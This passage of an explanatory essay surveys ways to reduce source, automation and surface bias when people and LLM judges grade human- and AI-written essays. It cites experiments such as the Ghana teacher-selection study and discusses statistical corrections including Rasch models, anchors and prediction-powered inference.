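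Blind scoring is meant to reduce source bias. Researchers remove names, labels and giveaways such as a chatbot's disclaimer, then mix human and AI texts in random order without telling graders that there are two kinds. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used a typical procedure, in which graders with a master's degree or doctorate each scored five essays without knowing who had written them or under what conditions. Three or four graders scored each essay.

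Short batches are sensible because graders may learn to recognise AI text as they read more of it. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) studied graders of application essays for a teaching programme in Ghana, who were not told which answers a language model had written. At first they gave such answers about as much extra credit as GPT-4 did, but the extra credit fell by about half as they read more applications. The researchers think the graders learned to recognise AI prose. However, they did not ask the graders to guess which answers were AI-written, so the graders may instead have tired of reading similar answers.

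Recording graders' guesses would help separate these explanations. Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers for a guess after every essay, which may have encouraged suspicion. Asking once, after a grader has finished the batch, avoids this, though the grader will remember the essays less well.

Researchers can measure source bias, instead of trying to prevent it, by randomly assigning the label each grader sees on a text. If half the graders see each text labelled as a student's and half see it labelled as ChatGPT's, the bias also cancels out when researchers compare the average scores of human and AI texts, because both kinds of text carry each label equally often.

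The label experiments on style, Wikipedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs can test whether the effect of labels cancels out when results with true and reversed labels are averaged. If it does, the average should match the result without labels. The two are within about 1.3 percentage points of each other on three of the tasks, and within 2.9 points on news summaries.

A researcher can also use the measured bias to adjust the scores from an ordinary blind study. If an AI label lowers a text's score by 0.3 points, a grader's suspicion that AI wrote the text lowers it by the same amount, and graders in the blind study suspect 60% of the AI essays and 20% of the human ones, then bias has lowered the AI essays' average score by 0.12 points relative to that of the human essays.

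The method fails if graders do not believe the labels. A grader who recognises ChatGPT's prose under a student's name may mark it down anyway, which would make the measured label effect too small. Half the labels are also false, so the researcher has to deceive the graders and tell them afterwards.

One experiment can measure both a label's effect on graders and their deference to a machine. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Hedier Tajali registered such a trial, *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), in the AEA RCT Registry. They planned to have 3,000 teachers mark identical work under randomly chosen student names. A third would work alone, a third would have an ordinary chatbot, and a third would have an assistant built to be either fair or harsh. Replacing the names with "student" and "ChatGPT" would test the same graders for source bias and automation bias. The adapted trial would also need a lenient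 assistant, because people may defer differently to generous advice.

### Scoring before seeing any advice

Graders can avoid automation bias by committing to a score before they see a machine's. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), the author, who was the only human grader, marked a sample of 35 handwritten exam papers before looking at any of the program's marks, kept the two sets in separate files, and compared them only when both were final. This protects the human marks from the program's influence, but marks from a single grader can't show how repeatable the marking is.

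Some of the graders in Ghana entered a grade from 1 to 5 for each answer, then saw GPT-4's grade and could revise their own. When the two differed, they revised only 28.5% of the time, usually by about one point. On average, they moved a little under a quarter of the way towards GPT-4's grade. The pathology specialists studied by Rosbach and colleagues, who had made their first estimates two weeks earlier, gave the AI's estimates more weight (0.44). The graders in Ghana may have been more resistant because they had just committed to a grade. The experiment can't confirm this, because no group saw GPT-4's grade before giving their own.

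The graders were much more willing to lower a grade (62% of the time) than to raise one (23%). That resembles the Greek teachers' deference to harsh AI marks. But GPT-4 graded generously, so a human grade was more likely to be too high when GPT-4's was lower.

The grade to use as a human score is the first one, entered before the grader sees the machine's advice, though it is not quite free of the machine's influence. Graders who knew that advice was coming spent about 10% less time before entering their first grade. But their first grades averaged 3.02, against 2.96 for graders without assistance, and matched GPT-4's grades as often as the unassisted graders' did. Not telling graders beforehand that they will receive advice would remove the temptation to hurry.

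A study that needs only human scores has no reason to show graders AI advice. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to leave a question unanswered, although the advice was usually wrong. Without payment for accuracy, people with AI advice answered more questions but got fewer right than people without it. Paying for accuracy only partly corrected this. Graders therefore need the option to record, before they see any AI advice, that they cannot judge an essay.

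None of this stops a grader from secretly asking a chatbot. Graders in the learning experiment were told to look up factual claims, which is sensible but also gives them a reason to open a browser. Supervised grading with a fixed set of reference material is safer but more expensive.

### Planting errors that graders should catch

Researchers can check for surface bias by planting errors in the text, because they then know what a careful reader should find. In an essay, they might invent a quotation, reverse a cause and its effect, or delete the reason that supports a conclusion.

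The most useful design is to plant the same errors in human and AI essays and measure how many the graders catch. Suppose they catch 12 of 20 planted errors in the human essays but only 6 of 20 in the AI essays, and also mark 6 genuine errors in each group. By raw count, the two groups of essays look equally accurate. Dividing by the catch rates of 60% and 30% gives an estimated 10 genuine errors in the human essays and 20 in the AI essays. This estimate assumes that genuine errors are as hard to find as planted ones.

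That assumption is often doubtful. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) had a language model write contradictions into research papers to test AI reviewers, then asked people whether a sample of 50 contradictions read naturally. They judged that 34% did not flow from one sentence to the next, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. A reader might notice a contradiction that fits awkwardly with the surrounding text without following the argument.

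The kind of error planted also matters, because a test made up only of false statements would not cover missing reasons, which are a common fault in essays. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something the paper needed. People may be better or worse than these systems at noticing omissions.

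Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system that flagged everything as wrong would have scored well. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) avoids this by including a clean copy of each paper beside three copies with errors, ranging from subtle to blatant. Tests of human graders need clean copies too. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, one correct figure looked wrong to anyone who did not know the accounting rules, and only 21% of people handled it correctly.

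A program can take over some of the checking. Graders of AI answers in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, and reported being overwhelmed by verification. *Plausibility as Failure* suggests adding automated detectors of inconsistencies and invented references. If the detectors' findings go into a separate accuracy score that graders never see, graders cannot defer to them.

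### Separate criteria and trained experts

Scoring language, argument and evidence separately limits how much fluency can raise an essay's score, though a halo effect can still carry credit from one criterion to another. Separate scores also show which criteria graders disagree on, which a single total would hide. For example, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found that language models often scored grammar and spelling conventions more harshly than people did.

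A detailed rubric does not guarantee agreement. The Ghanaian programme defined each grade for each of its six questions, but two graders gave the same answer the same grade only 44% of the time. An experiment with LLM judges suggests why. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) removed the detailed criteria from exam questions but kept the official answers, and the judges' reliability hardly changed (0.88 to 0.89). When Lin also removed the official answers, reliability fell to 0.63. If people behave similarly, an answer to compare with helps graders more than a longer description of good work, but most essay questions have no official answer.

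Before graders score the argument, researchers could correct the spelling and grammar of every essay without changing its ideas, so that the essays would differ less in polish. This would not reduce validity if graders scored language separately, using the original text, but the editor must be careful not to fix the reasoning.

Trained experts should be less easily impressed by polish. The experts in Wu and Aji's study, for example, penalised major falsehoods. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, cite research that found few large grader effects in the big, well-trained pools that testing companies use. AI developers more often hire crowdworkers or experts for short projects, and their pools may show more of these effects.

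Expertise and training do not guarantee trustworthy scores either. Hardy's *All that Glitters* analysed expert ratings of classroom teaching with very low reliability, and found that standard statistics could hide how poor both the labels and the models were. The Ghanaian graders had been trained to apply the criteria strictly. AI authorship was not one of the criteria, yet they came to give AI-written answers less credit relative to GPT-4's grades.

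Graders who practise on scored examples can learn which scores are usual without learning to recognise better writing. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), an AI marked physics essays about 14 marks lower than people did. Given five essays with their human marks as examples, it came within 2.3 marks of the human average. But the human markers agreed poorly with one another, so the AI could have learned only the usual marks. The learning experiment gave graders a reason to learn the usual scores, because they had a better chance of a bonus if their scores resembled other graders' scores. This rewards graders for sharing a bias. A bonus for catching planted errors would be better, although Beck and colleagues found no clear benefit from paying for accuracy.

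### Grades tested against later performance

All of these remedies are meant to improve the scores, but none of them shows what the right score was. Awuah and colleagues came closer to knowing it, because some of the applicants later taught a mock lesson.

The programme places graduates in poor rural schools. Applicants write six short essays, and those who score at least 18 out of 30 can attend an assessment day with a problem-solving exercise, a group activity, a mock lesson and an interview. Those who average at least 50 out of 100 that day receive an offer. The researchers randomly assigned each of 697 applications to one of three procedures for deciding who went forward: grading by humans, grading by GPT-4, or grading by humans who could revise their grades after seeing GPT-4's. The assessors that day had not graded the essays and did not know which procedure had selected each applicant.

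| | Human only | Human with AI advice | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 194 | 328 | 175 |
| Passed the essay stage | 59.3% | 66.2% | 92.6% |
| Attended the assessment day | 28.4% | 32.9% | 48.0% |
| Received an offer | 20.6% | 25.3% | 38.9% |
| Accepted the offer | 14.9% | 16.5% | 26.3% |

After adjustment for differences between the groups, AI-only grading raised the share of applicants who received an offer by 17.4 percentage points and the share hired by 10.9 points. AI advice produced no statistically significant gain over human grading, though the interval for offers runs from about −3 to 12 points.

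A study that treated the human grades as the gold standard would have reached the opposite conclusion, that GPT-4 was the worse grader. GPT-4 gave the same grade as a human on 36% of answers, while two humans agreed on 44%, and GPT-4's grades were 0.7 points higher on average.

We can use the assessment day to decide between them because its errors have a different source. If essay graders all admire long words, they will agree with one another, but applicants who use long words will not teach a better mock lesson. A bias the graders share will not help them predict the assessment-day result, unless the assessors share it too.

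Much of the reported gain may come from leniency. GPT-4 passed nearly everyone, and applicants who never reach the assessment day can't receive an offer. In the human-only group, about 35% of those who passed the essay stage received an offer. If the applicants rejected in that group would have done equally well, passing every applicant would have led to offers for about 35% of the group, not far below GPT-4's 38.9%.

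Awuah and colleagues address this by comparing only the applicants whom each procedure ranked highest. In the human-only group, 32% of the top 50 and 33% of the top 10 received an offer, so the human ranking was almost useless for telling good applicants from the best. In the AI-only group, the rate was 17 points higher for the top 50 and 38 points higher for the top 10. These groups are small and the intervals wide (roughly 5 to 70 points for the top 10), but leniency can't easily explain the pattern. GPT-4's grades also predicted scores on the assessment day better than the human grades did.

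The results are also relevant to source bias. On a five-point scale, the human graders marked AI-written answers about 0.17 points lower, relative to other answers, than GPT-4 did. Yet under AI-only grading, about 43% of applicants with fully AI-written applications received an offer, compared with 37% of the others. So marking AI-written answers lower does not seem to have helped the programme find better teachers.

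These results don't show that GPT-4 judges prose better than human graders do. A rubric for comparing human and AI writing has to measure the texts, but the outcome here is a measure of the applicants. Someone who recognised every fault in an AI essay might still predict that outcome badly if good teachers often submitted weak essays. The assessors were also human, and might have favoured fluent speakers for the same reasons that graders favour fluent essays. Outcomes for the applicants' pupils would be a stronger test.

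For many AI texts, no such outcome exists. The GPT essays in the 2023 study, for example, have no author who could be interviewed. Some kinds of writing can be tested on readers, who can try to follow a set of instructions or answer questions about a topic after reading an explanation of it. An essay on a character in a novel has no comparable test. Its persuasiveness is no substitute, since a confident tone can persuade people of something false.

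### What a statistical model can correct

When no outcome is available, researchers can try to estimate the graders' errors from the scores themselves. A many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, treats each score as the result of several influences. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish write it as

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k.

Here P_k is the probability that a text receives score k, θ is the text's quality, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, ρ is the grader's severity, and τ_k is how hard it is to get from score k − 1 to score k. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring scores. Severe graders make the higher score less likely for every text, so the model can raise the quality estimates for texts that happened to get severe graders. The sets of texts that graders score must overlap, because if one group scores only texts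 that nobody else scores, its low scores could come from either severe graders or bad texts.

They applied the model to 6,312 ratings that 15 graders gave to news summaries, most of them written by language models. The correction changed the ranking of the systems that wrote the summaries. They also tried to include the system that wrote each summary as a further influence on the ratings, but could not estimate that version. Of their models, it would have come closest to measuring bias towards a particular source.

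*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) includes such a term in a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Its models predict a score from who graded the text, which system wrote it, and an interaction between the two. The interaction shows whether a program, compared with a human grader, gives especially high scores to one system's texts. The models are Bayesian, so they give a range of plausible values for each effect, which is useful when there are few scores. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate them on simulated data, with a human expert as the comparison. *Rating the Raters* (2026) also uses interactions, to find the questions on which language models differ from human graders of hate speech. As with e-rater, we can't tell from such a difference which grader is wrong.

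For example, suppose three graders score one human essay and one AI essay. They differ only in their attitude to AI text, which raises or lowers the AI essay's score.

| Grader | Human essay | AI essay | Bias if B is neutral | Bias if C is neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.3 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| B | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0 | −1.0 |
| C | 4.0 | 4.8 | +1.0 | 0 |

The AI essay deserves 3.8 if B is neutral, which makes it worse than the human essay, or 4.8 if C is neutral, which makes it better. The observed scores are the same in both cases, so we can't calculate from them alone which case is true.

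*Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (Gamba, Ha and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. It studies Community Notes, the system on X that decides which fact-checking notes to show by trying to separate a note's quality from its reviewers' politics. For any two notes with different political leanings, moving the political neutral point can reverse which one ranks higher while explaining every rating equally well. The software chooses its neutral point for mathematical convenience. The paper shows that, assuming quality is unrelated to political leaning, this choice recovers true quality only if the reviewers are neutral on average.

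Under the same assumption, we could take the average of the three scores, 3.97, as the AI essay's quality in the example. But most of the label experiments found a penalty for AI text, which is a reason to doubt the assumption.

Researchers can replace the assumption with an anchor, which is a text of known quality. Suppose a researcher removes the reasons from an AI essay until the rubric allows it only a 2, and the graders give it 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0. Grader B, who gave the 2.0, is then the neutral grader, and the original AI essay deserves 3.8. This works if each grader's bias is the same for both essays. A bias towards polish may differ between them, because graders who overlook a slightly weak argument may still notice a missing one.

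Lin tested LLM judges with anchors of this kind, using blank answer sheets, which should earn nothing, and official answers, which should earn full marks. The blank sheets got zero every time and the official answers averaged 99%. But eight of the 24 questions had no official answer because the exam boards do not publish them for essays and translations. Anchors at the ends of the scale also do not test the middle, where most disagreements about AI essays occur.

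An anchor can share the graders' bias, for instance if the expert who set its score also likes polished prose. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows that two anchors and two judges are enough to estimate this shared bias if a single common factor accounts for all the shared error. That assumption can't be tested, and a bias that affects every judge and anchor equally would be mistaken for quality. Sunkavalli ran a preliminary check on two real panels, one of people and one of language models, and both failed it.

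### Correcting a machine with a few human scores

Another approach uses an LLM judge for most of the texts and people for a small sample. Prediction-powered inference, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) presents it, calculates

corrected average = judge's average − average of (judge's score − human score) in the sample.

If an LLM judge gives 3,000 AI essays an average score of 4.6, and scores a random sample of 200 of them half a point higher on average than people do, the corrected average is 4.1. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes a similar correction for pass-or-fail judgements, using the judge's success rates on answers that people have labelled right and on those they have labelled wrong.

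Kucia and colleagues found that a few human-scored essays were often enough to detect a language model's harshness on grammar, though content and organisation typically needed many more.

These corrections remove the judge's bias relative to the human scores, but not any bias in the human scores themselves. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls the human sample a "gold set" and the corrected estimate "provably unbiased", which is true only if the human scores are unbiased. If the graders in the example took 0.4 points off AI essays, the true average was 4.5, and the correction increased the error in the judge's figure from 0.1 to 0.4.

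Still, the method makes careful human grading more affordable, because a team that cannot pay several experts to score 3,000 essays blind and under supervision might be able to pay for 200.

### Is it better to leave human graders out?

Bevilacqua and colleagues avoided a possibly biased reference by not using human scores for GPT's essays. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues more broadly against treating human judgement as the gold standard, citing evidence that human evaluators can be more biased than the models they check. Machines can also be more consistent. When GPT-4 graded the Ghanaian answers twice, it changed about 20% of its grades, while two people disagreed on 56% of the answers.

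A study of how scoring programs differ from one another doesn't need human scores, and neither does a test with checkable answers. Using no human scores may also be better than collecting hurried ones from unsupervised crowdworkers and treating them as a gold standard.

But the programs learned from human judgements, so leaving people out of the final stage does not remove human biases and makes them harder to examine. It also leaves no evidence of how readers see the essays, which matters if they are meant for readers. In the 2023 study, the programs disagreed about whether GPT's essays were better than the human ones, and the researchers had little basis for deciding which program was right.

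A better study would also have collected blind human scores for a few hundred of the essays and measured the graders' biases. Suppose those graders had put GPT's essays 0.4 points ahead, and that a label experiment and the graders' guesses implied that source bias had lowered GPT's scores by 0 to 0.2 points. Suppose also that a comparison of plain and polished versions implied that surface bias had raised them by 0.1 to 0.3 points. GPT's true lead would then be between 0.1 and 0.5 points, before allowing for sampling error. That range is wide, but it would have been evidence that the GPT essays were better, and a reason to doubt the programs that ranked them lower.
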